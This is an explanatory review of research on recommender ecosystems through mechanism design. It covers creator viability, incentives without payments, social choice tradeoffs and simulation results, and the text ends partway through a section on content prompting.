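# Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz on recommender ecosystems and mechanism design

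## What the paper proposes

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos, songs or products, to show each user. On most platforms, outsiders make those items, and they keep doing so partly because the recommender sends them an audience. A "recommender ecosystem" is the recommender together with the users, creators, vendors, advertisers and others whose behaviour it affects. "Creator" here means anyone who supplies items, whether a musician or a shop.

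Craig Boutilier, Martin Mladenov and Guy Tennenholtz, all of Google Research, think that most work on recommenders ignores the ecosystem and that this leaves users significantly worse off. They argued this at length in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (September 2023), then cut it to nine pages for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in Vancouver in early 2024, under the title *Recommender Ecosystems: A Mechanism Design Perspective on Holistic Modeling and Optimization*. Both are position papers, with definitions, one worked example and a long list of open problems, but no new experiments.

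The fields combined in the agenda closely match Craig Boutilier's own interests. His Google Research page lists preference elicitation, social choice, mechanism design and reinforcement learning, among others. He came to Google in 2015 from the University of Toronto. Guy Tennenholtz works on reinforcement learning and recommender ecosystems, according to his Google Research page. Mladenov had already helped build software for simulating recommenders, which he and a colleague announced in *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (2021).

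### How a recommender chooses

Most recommenders represent each user and item as an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space. An item close to a user is treated as a good match. The positions come largely from past behaviour. In a method called collaborative filtering, if two people have watched many of the same videos, the system can offer one of them what the other liked.

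Google's *Candidate generation overview* lists three common measures of closeness: the distance between the two points, the cosine of the angle between them, and the dot product, which multiplies the numbers pairwise and adds up the results. The choice of measure can change which item ranks first. Suppose a user is at (1, 1), item A is at (1, 1) and item B is at (3, 1). A ranks first by distance and cosine because it matches the user exactly, but B ranks first by dot product, with a score of 4 to A's 2. Items that appear often in the training data tend to have long vectors like B's, so a system that uses the dot product can favour items that are already popular.

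Boutilier and his co-authors use a simplified recommender in which each creator makes one item. A user's closeness to an item is treated as the user's utility, a number for how much the outcome is worth to that user. They know this is crude. Taken literally, it would mean that a music service should play each user's favourite song for ever.

A recommender of this kind usually gives each user the closest item available now. The authors call this myopic, because it ignores later effects, and local, because it ignores effects on anyone else. They object that recommendations have both kinds of effect. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, make the same point in engineering terms by treating the recommender, users and creators as one coupled dynamical system. They note that recommended items now account for the overwhelming majority of what people consume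 on platforms, and that promoting creators who already draw engagement makes it harder for newcomers to get noticed.

### The omniscient, omnipotent, benevolent recommender

The long version starts from a deliberately unrealistic ideal, a recommender that is omniscient, omnipotent and benevolent. Dropping each assumption exposes a different part of the problem.

An omniscient recommender knows what every user wants and what every creator needs. Real systems have to infer tastes from clicks, views and purchases, which are unreliable evidence because people click on items that are popular or at the top of the list. Platforms can't observe some outcomes at all. For example, a shop can record that someone bought a camera, but not whether it suited the pictures they wanted to take.

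An omnipotent platform could decide which items exist. Its task would then resemble facility location, the operations research problem of where to build a limited number of warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Items would take the place of warehouses, and users the place of customers. But creators have their own skills, costs and beliefs about what will sell, and they can refuse the platform's requests. The authors describe two creators who split one audience. If the platform asks one of them to try something slightly different, she may decline, hoping that it will ask the other instead and spare her the risk.

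Benevolence is the assumption that the platform acts only for the good of the participants. A platform also earns money from its matches, and Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz accept that its interests may conflict with its role as designer of the rules. Even a benevolent platform would have to decide how much weight to give each participant's good.

### Eight users and two creators

The paper's one worked example assumes omniscience but not omnipotence. It has two creators, P1 and P2, and eight users, each of whom makes one request per period. Five users (red in the paper's diagram) are closer to P1 and three (blue) are closer to P2. The viability threshold is four users, and a creator who gets fewer in a period leaves for good. The authors adapted the example from a fuller model of matching under such thresholds in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov,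 Creager and colleagues, 2020).

A myopic recommender sends everyone to the nearer creator. P1 gets five users, P2 gets three, and P2 leaves. The recommender then has only P1 to offer, so the three blue users get a poor match in every later period. This is an equilibrium, a state that persists because no party changes its behaviour.

The recommender can fix this by sending one red user, who is almost indifferent between the two creators, to P2. Each creator then has four users, and both stay.

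| | P1's audience | P2's audience | Users without their best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic matching, first period | 5 | 3 | None |
| Myopic matching, every later period | 8 | Gone | Three blue users |
| Repaired matching, every period | 4 | 4 | One red user |

A little algebra, which the authors leave out, shows when the repair pays. Let $d$ be what the red user loses per period by going to P2, and $g$ what each blue user loses per period once P2 has gone. Over $T$ periods the repaired matching beats the myopic one by

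$$3g(T-1) - dT.$$

In a single period the repair is a loss of $d$, which is why a myopic system never makes it. Over two periods it produces a net gain if $3g$ is greater than $2d$, and over a long run $3g$ need only be greater than $d$. If no red users were near P2, $d$ could exceed $3g$, and a platform maximising the users' total utility would let P2 leave, as Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz acknowledge. The argument is therefore not a general case for protecting small creators.

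The three blue users and P2 gain, while the red user and P1 lose. Boutilier and colleagues call both losses small, which is fair for the red user but depends on the comparison for P1. P1 drops from five users to four compared with the first period, but from eight to four, half its audience, compared with the state the myopic policy settles into. They also remark that the repair raises the creators' total utility if utility means engagement. That holds only if users engage more with content that suits them better, since the total number of recommendations is eight either way.

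In the repaired state, both creators sit exactly on the threshold, so the platform would lose one if a single user skipped one period. With seven users, or a threshold of five, no matching could keep both. The authors list the example's unrealistic assumptions: tastes never change, creators follow one crude rule, the platform has full information, nobody behaves strategically, there is no rival platform, and the objective is very simple. They present relaxing these assumptions as the research programme.

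### Mechanism design and its translation

When the platform lacks full information, it has to rely on people who may gain by misrepresenting what they know. Mechanism design addresses this problem. It is the branch of economics that designs rules so that self-interested people with private information produce a desired outcome. Leonid Hurwicz founded the field in 1960 and shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on that award explains mechanism design using the sale of a piano.

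The piano is worth $x$ to its owner, Erika, and $y$ to Peter, and neither knows the other's value. A sale would benefit both whenever $y$ is greater than $x$. Suppose they each name a price simultaneously and, if Peter's is higher, trade at the midpoint. Erika does better by naming more than $x$, and Peter by naming less than $y$. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when $y$ exceeds $x$ by at least a quarter. Because the values are private, some sales that would have helped both never happen. Theorists can calculate how small a good rule can make this loss, and they have proved that no other rule would do better on average in this case.

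In the general form a mechanism has a set $A$ of possible actions, each of which leads, perhaps with some randomness, to an outcome $o$. Every participant $g$ has a utility function $v_g$ over outcomes, which the designer does not know. The designer also has a social choice function $C$, the rule that says how one party's utility is weighed against another's. If the designer did know all the utilities, written together as $v$, the right action would be

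$$a^*_v = \arg\max_{a \in A} \mathbb{E}\,[C(v, o)],$$

the one with the highest expected social value. Since the designer does not know them, the rules must give participants moves to make, and must turn those moves into an outcome, in such a way that the equilibrium is the outcome that $C$ would have picked. Economists call this implementing the social choice function.

The authors map each element onto a recommender. The eight-user example makes the mapping concrete.

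| Mechanism design | Recommender | In the eight-user example |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Users and creators; also vendors, advertisers, regulators, rival platforms | Eight users, P1 and P2 |
| Action | The joint set of recommendations to all users, or a policy for making them over time | Who goes to which creator |
| Outcome | What users consume and how much engagement creators get | Each user's match and each creator's audience |
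| Utility | What those outcomes are worth to each party | Closeness for users; an audience of at least four for creators |
| Private information | Tastes, skills, costs, beliefs | The threshold of four, if the platform had to ask for it |
| Social choice function | The platform's objective | The sum of the users' utilities |

The private-information row shows what the framework adds. A creator who is asked how many users she needs has a reason to overstate the number, because a higher number may bring her more users. But if P2 claimed to need five while P1 truthfully said four, the platform would need nine users and has only eight, so it might drop P2 altogether. The authors compare the creator to a bidder in an auction, who wants to bid below her true value but not so low that she loses.

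The last row reflects the designer's values. The repair scores higher if the designer adds up users' utilities. It also scores higher if only the worst-off user counts, provided a blue user without P2 fares worse than the red user does with P2. The myopic result scores higher under a rule that gives P1's audience enough weight. A platform might also limit regret, meaning how much worse off a user is than under the policy that would suit that user best; under the repair, the red user's regret is $d$. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz argue for writing the function down because a platform makes such tradeoffs anyway and should make them deliberately, though theorems on social choice rule out any formula that everyone must accept.

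They do not think textbook mechanism design will work as it stands. Much of the theory relies on direct mechanisms, in which participants report all their preferences, but nobody can rank millions of videos, and many people have no settled view of things they have not yet seen. The theory also depends on payments to keep people honest, and a video platform typically cannot charge viewers or creators for a recommendation. Online advertising is an encouraging but partial precedent. Its auctions do elicit what advertisers are willing to pay. However, advertisers pay in money, which makes their utilities easy to compare, and advertising systems model what users will do far more than what is good for them.

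The agenda therefore includes other tools. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which sequences of actions produce good results over time, would handle effects that appear only after many recommendations. Generative models would turn a point in embedding space, which people can't interpret, into a description or picture that a creator could work from.

### What the authors mean by health

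Boutilier and his co-authors define a "healthy" ecosystem as one that can generate significant value for all participants over the long run. This is more demanding than what people in the field usually mean by the term, which is that the recommender can offer users a diverse selection. They add that a healthy system anticipates and responds to change, as tastes shift, new ways of making things appear, and communities form and break up.

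In the eight-user example, keeping P2 improves both health and diversity, but a platform can improve one without the other. It could sustain a hundred genres by sending people things they dislike, and would then score well on diversity and badly on value. Conversely, the authors point out that one creator with a large budget may make something better than ten creators with a tenth of it each, so some concentration can benefit users. De Pasquale and colleagues treat the same rich-get-richer pattern mainly as a harm.

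On this view, much of the damage to the ecosystem's health comes from information asymmetry, because the platform knows more about overall demand and supply than any creator does. A creator whose video fails cannot tell whether nobody wants that kind of video, this one was badly made, or many others had already made it, and each case calls for a different response. The platform has the data to tell these cases apart, but creators now mostly rely on wasteful trial and error. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz propose that platforms share some of this data in aggregate, to avoid exposing individual users or competitors, and steer creators towards unmet demand.

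The definition is sensible, but so far it only sets a general goal. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz give no measure of health, and "value for all participants" can't be used to rank two platforms until someone chooses a social choice function.

### Whether modelling everyone is necessary

In the abstract of the long version, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz write that explicitly modelling the incentives and behaviour of all actors is "strictly necessary" to maximise the value the system brings those actors. In the conference version they write that it "is needed", a softer wording that is easier to defend.

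The example proves that a recommender with perfect knowledge of its users' tastes, but no model of its creators, can leave those users worse off. This one case refutes the assumption that serving each user best today serves users best overall. It does not show that every actor needs a model, since it involves only users and creators and represents each creator by a single number.

Neither version of the paper contains data on how often the problem arises on real platforms or how large it is. The harm occurs only when a creator is just short of viability, their fans have no good substitute, no newcomer fills the gap, and some other users would hardly mind being moved to that creator. This seems plausible for niche content, but on a platform with thousands of near-identical creators in each genre, losing one might barely affect users. "Maximise" is also a strict standard, because a policy can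 miss the maximum by a very small margin, and a platform would want to know the margin before paying for a model of everyone.

Theoretical work suggests that the margin can be small. *How Bad is Top-$K$ Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023) studies a recommender that shows each user the $K$ best-matching items while creators choose what to make. Creators might all make sports videos because most users like sports, leaving the minority with nothing. The paper measures this loss by the price of anarchy, which is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, so 1 means no loss. Earlier work on a simpler model, with one recommendation per user, had found values as bad as 2, or half the achievable welfare. The 2023 paper gives an upper bound of $1 + O(1/\log K)$, which slowly approaches 1 as the list grows. Going from ten items to a hundred only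 halves the bound on the excess over 1.

This counts against "strictly necessary" as a general claim, because an ordinary recommender with no model of individual creators comes close to the best outcome. It does not contradict the eight-user example, where creators can only stay or leave, not change what they make. But the ceiling holds only if $K$ is greater than one, users' choices are slightly random, and creators compete for engagement rather than exposure. The last condition depends on how the platform rewards creators, so even this optimistic result requires the platform to set the right incentives.

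## What theory shows about applying mechanism design to recommenders

A platform that wants to set the right incentives can draw on more than sixty years of research in mechanism design, but the standard assumptions about preferences and payments fit recommenders poorly. The theory also takes the designer's objective as given. Boutilier and colleagues therefore call for "nonstandard" mechanism design.

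### Learning what users want

Theorists concentrate on direct mechanisms because of the revelation principle. If some set of rules can implement a social choice function, then so can one in which participants report their preferences and have no reason to lie. This saves theorists from searching every possible set of rules, but it is little help to a platform whose users can't list their preferences. The platform has to infer them from behaviour, experiments and questions.

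Behavioural data cost nothing extra to collect and cover every user. But people tend to click on whatever is at the top, and the recommender also partly shapes their behaviour. People click on what the system shows them, the system shows popular items more often, and the resulting data make those items look better liked than they are.

A platform can also explore by showing users something unfamiliar to see how they react. Such a recommendation may be unlikely to suit the person who gets it but still be worthwhile, because the reaction improves the system's estimates for many similar users. Exploration therefore trades one user's good against another's, and Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz ask how much of it people will tolerate before they leave and how to share the burden fairly.

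Questions are more direct. A system can ask which of two films someone would prefer, ask about attributes such as price, or let the user reply to a suggestion by requesting something cheaper or more upbeat. But every question takes effort to answer, so the platform needs a way to decide when to stop asking. Decision theory offers the expected value of information. For a question $q$ with possible answers $r$, and items $i$ with utility $u(i)$, it is

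$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\max_i \mathbb{E}[u(i) \mid r]\Big] - \max_i \mathbb{E}[u(i)].$$

Suppose a system estimates a 60% chance that a user likes spicy food. If she does, restaurant A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 4; if she doesn't, A is worth 2 and B is worth 8. If the system doesn't ask, its best choice is A, with an expected value of 6.8. With a reliable answer it would always choose correctly, for an expected value of 9.2. The question is therefore worth 2.4, and the system should ask if the burden of answering is less than that. If the estimate were 95%, the question would be worth only 0.3. In practice, answers are noisy and nobody knows exactly how to put a value on annoyance. Users also have to believe that answering will get them something better.

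This gets harder when value depends on a sequence of items. Someone may love each of twenty songs and still dislike hearing them in a row because they sound alike. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz also suggest that a long run of mediocre videos may feel like a waste of time, while a very good session leaves little room for improvement. Adding up scores for single items would give the wrong value in both cases.

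Tastes also change, partly because of the recommendations. A person who has never heard jazz forms an opinion of it from what the system plays. Better measurement alone would not solve this, because the standard formula picks the best action for a given set of utilities and gives no clear answer when the action changes them. A platform could even score well by making people easier to please. Boutilier and colleagues identify the problem but have no theory of it.

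### Honest answers without payments

Boutilier and colleagues expect most strategic behaviour to come from creators. Users generally pick what they like and rarely think about how anyone else will respond. Some do act strategically, such as fans who inflate an artist's play counts, or a listener who plays a song she doesn't much like so she'll get more by the same artist. But few users could work out how to manipulate a whole ecosystem, or would gain much from it. Creators may have income or reputation at stake, and they already consider their rivals when choosing what to make.

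A creator who overstates her minimum audience may get a larger audience, but she risks getting none. Suppose she needs four users and believes that the platform will grant a claim of $m$ users, for $m$ between four and ten, with probability $(10-m)/6$, and will otherwise drop her. Claiming four guarantees her four users. Her best choice is to claim five, one more than she needs, which gives her an expected audience of about 4.2. Claiming six gives her an expected audience of 4, and claiming seven gives her 3.5.

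The standard remedy is to charge each participant for the loss that her claim imposes on the others, which removes the gain from exaggerating. Money would also help with the two creators who share an audience and each hope that the other will move, since the platform could compensate whoever did. Suppose instead that the platform can't use payments and asks the creators in turn. Let $b$ be what each gains once either of them moves, and $c$ what the one who moves loses by moving. If $b$ is greater than $c$ and the first creator refuses, the second will agree, since otherwise neither would move. The first can foresee this, so she refuses. The platform could threaten not to ask the second, but the first has little reason to believe it, since carrying out the threat would hurt the platform too.

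Advertising auctions are easier because one instrument, the price, both discourages exaggeration and puts all advertisers on a common scale.

Still, many content platforms pay creators. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, cite a forecast that platform payouts would supply 24.4% of US social media creators' revenue in 2026, against 59% from sponsored content. In their main model, the platform rewards creators only with attention. A bigger audience induces a creator to put in more effort, which improves the content and attracts more viewers. They derive the most profitable mechanism for an advertising-funded platform that does not know creators' abilities or how much viewers value quality. It gives creators below an ability cutoff no audience and those just above it a substantial one. It also sends some viewers to content that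 isn't worth their time, to keep its makers working. If the platform can also pay money, then under a mild condition it rewards less able creators only with attention and adds cash for the most able. This is encouraging for the agenda because attention can substitute for much of the money, though the mechanism leaves some viewers worse off.

Another approach is to pay creators without asking about their costs. *Compensation Design* (2026) considers how to divide a fixed budget when payments depend only on the value that the platform observes. Creators can't gain by inflating their costs under such a rule, but the platform must still find one that leads the right people to take part. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025) finds that a platform can raise quality by charging creators an entry fee and adding the money to the reward pool. Its results for rank-based rewards assume that all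 creators have the same costs, although differences in costs are much of what makes the real problem hard.

### Planning over time

Researchers have often applied reinforcement learning to recommenders, but most of this work optimises for one user at a time. Planning further ahead for each user separately would not solve the ecosystem problem. In the eight-user example, the red user whose move would save P2 is always slightly better off with P1, so a system planning for that user alone would never recommend P2. The system has to plan for everyone jointly, and Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz judged in 2023 that research on this had barely begun.

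Dynamic mechanism design deals with the incentives of participants who come and go. Most of it concerns pricing, for example of tickets, shared rides or wholesale energy. Prices give participants a reason to be honest at each stage, and the theory usually assumes that the designer knows how the market will evolve. A video platform often has neither prices nor this knowledge. It has to learn how creators react while they are reacting, which gives them another reason to hold out, because a creator who agrees readily the first time shows the platform that she needs little incentive to change. Boutilier and his co-authors see promise in using reinforcement learning to find dynamic mechanisms, but they note that researchers have only sporadically studied dynamic mechanisms without payments.

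### Choosing what to optimise

Even a platform that knew everyone's utilities would have to decide how to combine them. The agenda discusses three main approaches: adding them up, putting the worst-off person first, or limiting each person's regret. A hypothetical example with three users and three policies shows how these approaches can lead to different choices.

| Policy | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Sum | Worst-off | Largest regret |
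|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 7 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 3 |

A has the highest total, though user 3 gets almost nothing. Putting the worst-off first selects B, which gives user 3 four more points than A does and each of the others four fewer. A cap of three on regret leaves only C, but that result depends on which alternatives count. If the platform discovered a fourth policy worth 14 to user 1, C would break the cap too, although nobody's experience of C would have changed. The designer therefore has to fix a baseline for regret.

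Some goals can't be expressed as any individual's utility. If two groups of voters never saw each other's news, public debate might suffer even though each user was happy with the feed. A social choice function can include a penalty for this separation. Few people would worry about the same separation in music, with one group of listeners hearing only electro house and another only indie folk.

Two theorems limit what any such function can do. Kenneth Arrow considered methods for combining people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking. He proved that no method can handle every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options using only people's rankings of those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. As Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz point out, this means that every non-dictatorial rule gives an unreasonable answer for some set of preferences.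 That set may be rare, so combining preferences isn't hopeless. The theorem also applies only to rankings. Adding up numerical utilities avoids it, but requires assuming that a 6 means the same for one user as for another.

Under the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a rule must be a dictatorship if it can select any of three or more outcomes, people may have any preferences, and honesty is always everyone's best policy. Payments or restrictions on the possible preferences can avoid this result. For example, suppose three users want a shared playlist as close as possible to their own points on a scale from calm to loud, at 2, 5 and 9. If the platform picks the median, 5, the user at 9 gains nothing by claiming to be at 20. In an embedding space with many dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate still gives users no reason to lie, but it may no longer minimise the total distance to their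 points. Boutilier and his co-authors suspect that this theorem matters slightly less in practice than Arrow's, because a profitable lie can be hard to work out and often changes little.

Neither theorem establishes who should choose the function. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz call this "the elephant in the room" and leave it open. A platform could count itself as one more participant, with its revenue as its utility, but it would then also decide how much weight to give itself. They suggest that constraints on the platform's policies may be necessary. They make a good case for writing the function down rather than leaving its tradeoffs to chance, but a weaker one for letting the platform write it, particularly if nobody outside the company can read it.

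In the model by Chen and colleagues, a platform that knew exactly how much each viewer valued quality would support the same content as a planner who cared only about viewers, then take the whole benefit through advertising. When this information is private to viewers, the platform values better content only to the extent that it can turn the benefit into advertising revenue, which can distort both what creators make and what viewers watch.

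### Stability and its price

Another group of theorems covers what happens when creators adapt to the recommender's rule. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) proves an early set of them. (This Tennenholtz is Moshe, of the Technion, not Guy, of Google.) In its model, each creator picks one item from a finite set and wants it displayed as often as possible. The recommender knows every user's satisfaction with every item, on a scale from 0 to 1, and shows each user at most one item.

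Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz want the recommender to be fair and stable. Fairness requires, among other things, that equally satisfying items have equal chances of being shown and that a user's favourite has a better chance than the rest. Stability requires that there is always an equilibrium, in which no creator would gain by switching alone. Their first theorem is that no recommender can be both fair and stable if it always shows something. The proof uses a game like rock, paper, scissors, in which each item loses to another. The creators would keep switching forever unless the recommender chose at random, which would be unfair because users' favourites would have no better chance than other items.

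Their solution is a recommender that sometimes shows nothing. It draws a random threshold between 0 and 1, then picks at random among the items whose satisfaction to the user reaches that threshold, or shows nothing if none does. They call this the Shapley mediator, after a standard way of dividing a group's earnings according to each member's contribution. They prove that creators under this rule always reach an equilibrium by making one improvement after another. The Shapley mediator is also the only fair and stable rule under which the chance of showing something equals the user's satisfaction with the best item available.

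In their worked example, a creator can make an all-round item that scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 with three users, or a second item that scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. Her rival's item scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. If the recommender always shows each user the best match, the all-round item wins one user and the second item wins two, so she makes the second. The users' total satisfaction is then 2.0, although 2.6 was possible. Under the Shapley mediator, she makes the all-round item and the total is 2.145, even though users see nothing 10% to 20% of the time.

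Creators' total displays at the worst equilibrium are always more than half the best possible number. Users' loss, however, can be arbitrarily large, both under the Shapley mediator and when the recommender always shows the best match. The more optimistic result for lists of $K$ items does not apply because here users see one item and creators compete for displays. If seeing nothing is as good for users as a perfect item, as it might be when the items are adverts that interrupt an app, their loss is bounded under the Shapley mediator but remains unbounded under the best-match rule. This work supports the agenda's claim that creators' reactions can defeat a recommender that gives each user the best match, but also shows that a stable rule can leave users badly off.

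*Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies creators who benefit from one another's work, for example because they write with AI tools that draw on it. Each creator chooses how much effort to put in, and that effort raises the quality of everyone's content and the return on everyone else's effort. The platform sees quality but not effort. If it gives all the attention to the best creator, or divides attention in proportion to quality, there may be no equilibrium.

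Ohayon and colleagues propose giving each creator a fixed maximum share of attention, multiplied by the quality of their work on a scale from 0 to 1. A rival's improvement can then only help a creator. They prove that an equilibrium always exists, and that one equilibrium is at least as good as any other for every creator and for total quality. As with the Shapley mediator, stability comes from withholding some attention from creators, which the platform directs to something else, such as AI-generated material.

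Finding the best maximum shares is harder. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time, and even a good approximation is infeasible in the worst case. On large random networks of creators, though, a simple method that favours creators with the lowest costs comes very close to the best result. The method requires those costs as input, and according to the agenda, creators are likely to misreport them.

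*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) shows the most direct conflict between stability and users' interests. In its model, publishers compete for citations in an AI system's answers, and each answer is a weighted average of the retrieved pages and the system's own knowledge. A publisher can move her page closer to what the system cites, but she incurs a penalty that grows with the distance from what she originally wrote. Of the rules that Dekel and colleagues analyse, only one guarantees that publishers eventually stop rewriting. Under that rule, credit rises linearly with closeness to the answer, and the system uses every publisher's page. The guarantee fails if the system retrieves only some of the pages, as many real ones do.

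They then ran 500 simulations per setting, with five publishers and up to 1,000 rounds. When the closest page took all the credit, publishers rarely reached a stable outcome. Yet this rule generally gave users the most relevant answers and citations, though its answers did worse when they came entirely from publishers' pages. Publishers fared worst under it because it pushed them into extreme changes. The best rule overall depended on how much weight the designer gave to publishers, answers and citations. The results support the agenda's case for choosing the weights explicitly, and they mean a platform shouldn't treat stability as a substitute for welfare.

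Classical mechanism design works much better when a platform can pay. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) models a platform that needs set amounts of content in several domains, such as sports and pop music. The platform buys content from human creators, whose costs are private, and uses generative AI to turn it into more content at almost no cost. The paper derives one mechanism that minimises the platform's payments and another that minimises creators' total costs. Under both, creators do best by reporting their costs truthfully. The payment-minimising mechanism treats each creator's cost as higher than reported, to account for the extra the platform must pay to get truthful reports. For example, if costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it treats a reported cost of 0.3 as 0.6.

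Ai and colleagues also prove that human work survives in every domain, and that platforms may buy more of it than they need in domains where it is especially useful to the AI in other domains. The survival result follows largely from their assumptions that human content gets more expensive to make as its quantity rises, and that each extra piece helps the AI less. Adding a data broker, who signs a contract with the platform before anyone knows the creators' costs, leaves both welfare and the platform's revenue lower than when a welfare-maximising platform buys directly, and the broker makes no profit. These results support the agenda's choice of framework, but in a setting where each creator has one number to report and the platform can pay creators to report it truthfully.

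## What simulations show about keeping and guiding creators

A platform that can't pay its creators still controls how large an audience each one gets. Researchers have used simulations to test what it can achieve with this control alone, first in keeping creators and then in influencing what they make.

### Keeping creators above the threshold

Mladenov and colleagues put the problem behind the eight-user example in general form. Their model divides time into periods and gives each creator $c$ a viability threshold of $\nu_c$ recommendations per period. The platform knows everyone's tastes and thresholds. It chooses $\pi_{q,c}$, the share of requests of type $q$ that it sends to creator $c$, and $y_c$, which is 1 if it keeps her and 0 if it lets her go. If $n_q$ is the number of requests of type $q$ in a period and $r(q,c)$ is what a match is worth to the user, the simplest version of the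 problem is

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ \sum_{q,c} n_q\,\pi_{q,c}\,r(q,c)$$

subject to

$$\sum_c \pi_{q,c}=1,\qquad \pi_{q,c}\le y_c,\qquad \sum_q n_q\,\pi_{q,c}\ \ge\ \nu_c\,y_c.$$

The platform maximizes users' total utility while answering every request, recommending only creators it keeps, and giving each of those at least her threshold. The objective does not include creators' utility, so the platform supports a creator only when doing so increases that total for users. If the number of requests of each type stays constant, the platform can solve the problem once and reuse the solution every period, and no policy that varies over time does better in the long run.

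This is a variant of facility location in which a warehouse closes if too few customers use it. It is NP-hard, but Mladenov and colleagues prove that a fast method, which adds creators one at a time starting with none, can always reach at least $1/e$ of the best possible total, or about 37%. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a new creator never adds more to a large set than to a smaller one. This guarantee is weak, and it does not cover the method used in the main experiments. That method lets $y_c$ be a fraction, which makes the problem easy, and then rounds the result. In early trials it ran faster than the one-at-a-time method and did at least as well.

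Their first worked example has six users and three creators, A, B and C, each of whom needs two users per period. A match is worth 2 minus the distance between user and creator. Users 1, 2, 4 and 6 each have a perfect match. Users 3 and 5 are almost halfway between two creators, so the nearer creator is worth $1+\varepsilon$ to them and the farther one $1-\varepsilon$, for a small $\varepsilon$.

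| Policy | Sent to A | Sent to B | Sent to C | Total reward per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, first period | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6 | $10+2\varepsilon$ |
| Myopic, later periods | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | Gone | $8+2\varepsilon$ |
| Best long-run matching | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | $10-2\varepsilon$ |
| User 3 sent straight to C | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 3, 6 | $9+\varepsilon$ |

Under the myopic policy, C leaves and user 6 gets B, which is worth nothing to her. Sending user 5 to C prevents this but leaves B one user short, so user 3 has to move to B. Users 3 and 5 each lose $2\varepsilon$. Unlike in the eight-user example, where moving one user was enough, saving one creator here endangers another, so a platform that dealt with creators one at a time could miss the best solution.

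The simulations used 50 creators and about 4,500 users, with a threshold of 80 users. Utility was minus the distance between user and creator, so an average welfare of zero would mean a perfect match for everyone. In the skewed version, popular subjects had many users and niche subjects had a few loyal ones. Myopic matching produced an average welfare of −5.68 and kept an average of 34.4 creators, while planned matching produced −3.40 and kept 42.0. When users were spread evenly, the welfare gap was smaller, with −2.41 for myopic matching and −1.23 for planned matching.

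Keeping all 50 creators would have taken 4,000 recommendations per period, around nine tenths of the total, so the researchers had made audiences scarce. But scarcity can't fully explain why myopic matching lost creators, because it still kept fewer than 12 of them in another experiment where recommendations were plentiful. There, about 900 users got four recommendations each and each creator needed only nine, so the total was roughly eight times what 50 creators required. The planned matching kept between 34 and 47, depending on how quickly extra recommendations lost their value to users.

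That rate also determined how the gains were distributed among users. When each further recommendation was worth a tenth of the one before, the planned matching raised average welfare from 13.49 to 18.02 and cut the largest regret of any user from 10.17 to 7.24, because the platform could support creators with recommendations that users hardly cared about. When all four recommendations counted equally, welfare rose from 48.59 to 63.62 but the largest regret did not fall (36.62 against 37.89, a difference within the variation between runs). Some of the best-served users ended up with less than under myopic matching. A platform that objects to this can subtract a penalty for the largest regret from its objective, though this somewhat reduces total welfare.

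Simply varying the recommendations does not have the same effect. A policy that picked creators at random, with a higher chance for those who suited the user, did worse than the myopic policy.

Mladenov and colleagues also ran the simulation with tastes estimated from film ratings and from Twitter follows, and the planned matching again kept more creators and served users better on average. The thresholds did not come from these data. In the film simulation, each of 250 films stood in for a creator and needed ten of the 1,000 users, so no policy could have kept more than 100 films. Because traffic fluctuates on real platforms, the researchers suggest raising the thresholds there to leave a safety margin. A larger margin would make the eight-user repair less fragile but would also divert more users from their best match.

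### Suggesting what to make

Creators in that model stay or leave but never change what they make. *Content Prompting* (Prasad, Mladenov and Boutilier, 2023) studies creators who never leave but decide each period what to make. They often decide badly because of information asymmetry. A creator whose videos fail sees only that few people watched, while the platform can often tell why. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz point out that the platform may also be able to use its model of tastes to estimate demand for items that nobody has made yet.

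In the model by Prasad and colleagues, an item's value to its creator is her skill at making it multiplied by the audience it attracts, with each user weighted by how well the item suits them. The creator has beliefs about her skill and audience for each item, makes the item she believes is most valuable, and corrects her beliefs about that item after making it.

An invented example shows how a creator can get stuck. She believes that option 1 is worth 3 and option 2 is worth 9, when the true values are 8 and 5. She makes option 2, discovers that it is worth only 5, and keeps making it because she still believes option 1 is worth 3. She would have to try option 1 to learn that it is worth 8, but her beliefs give her no reason to do so.

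A content prompt is a platform's suggestion that a creator make a certain kind of item, with a promised audience. How large the promise must be depends on her trust in the platform, a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. After a prompt she expects an audience of

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{her old estimate}+\lambda\times\text{the promise}.$$

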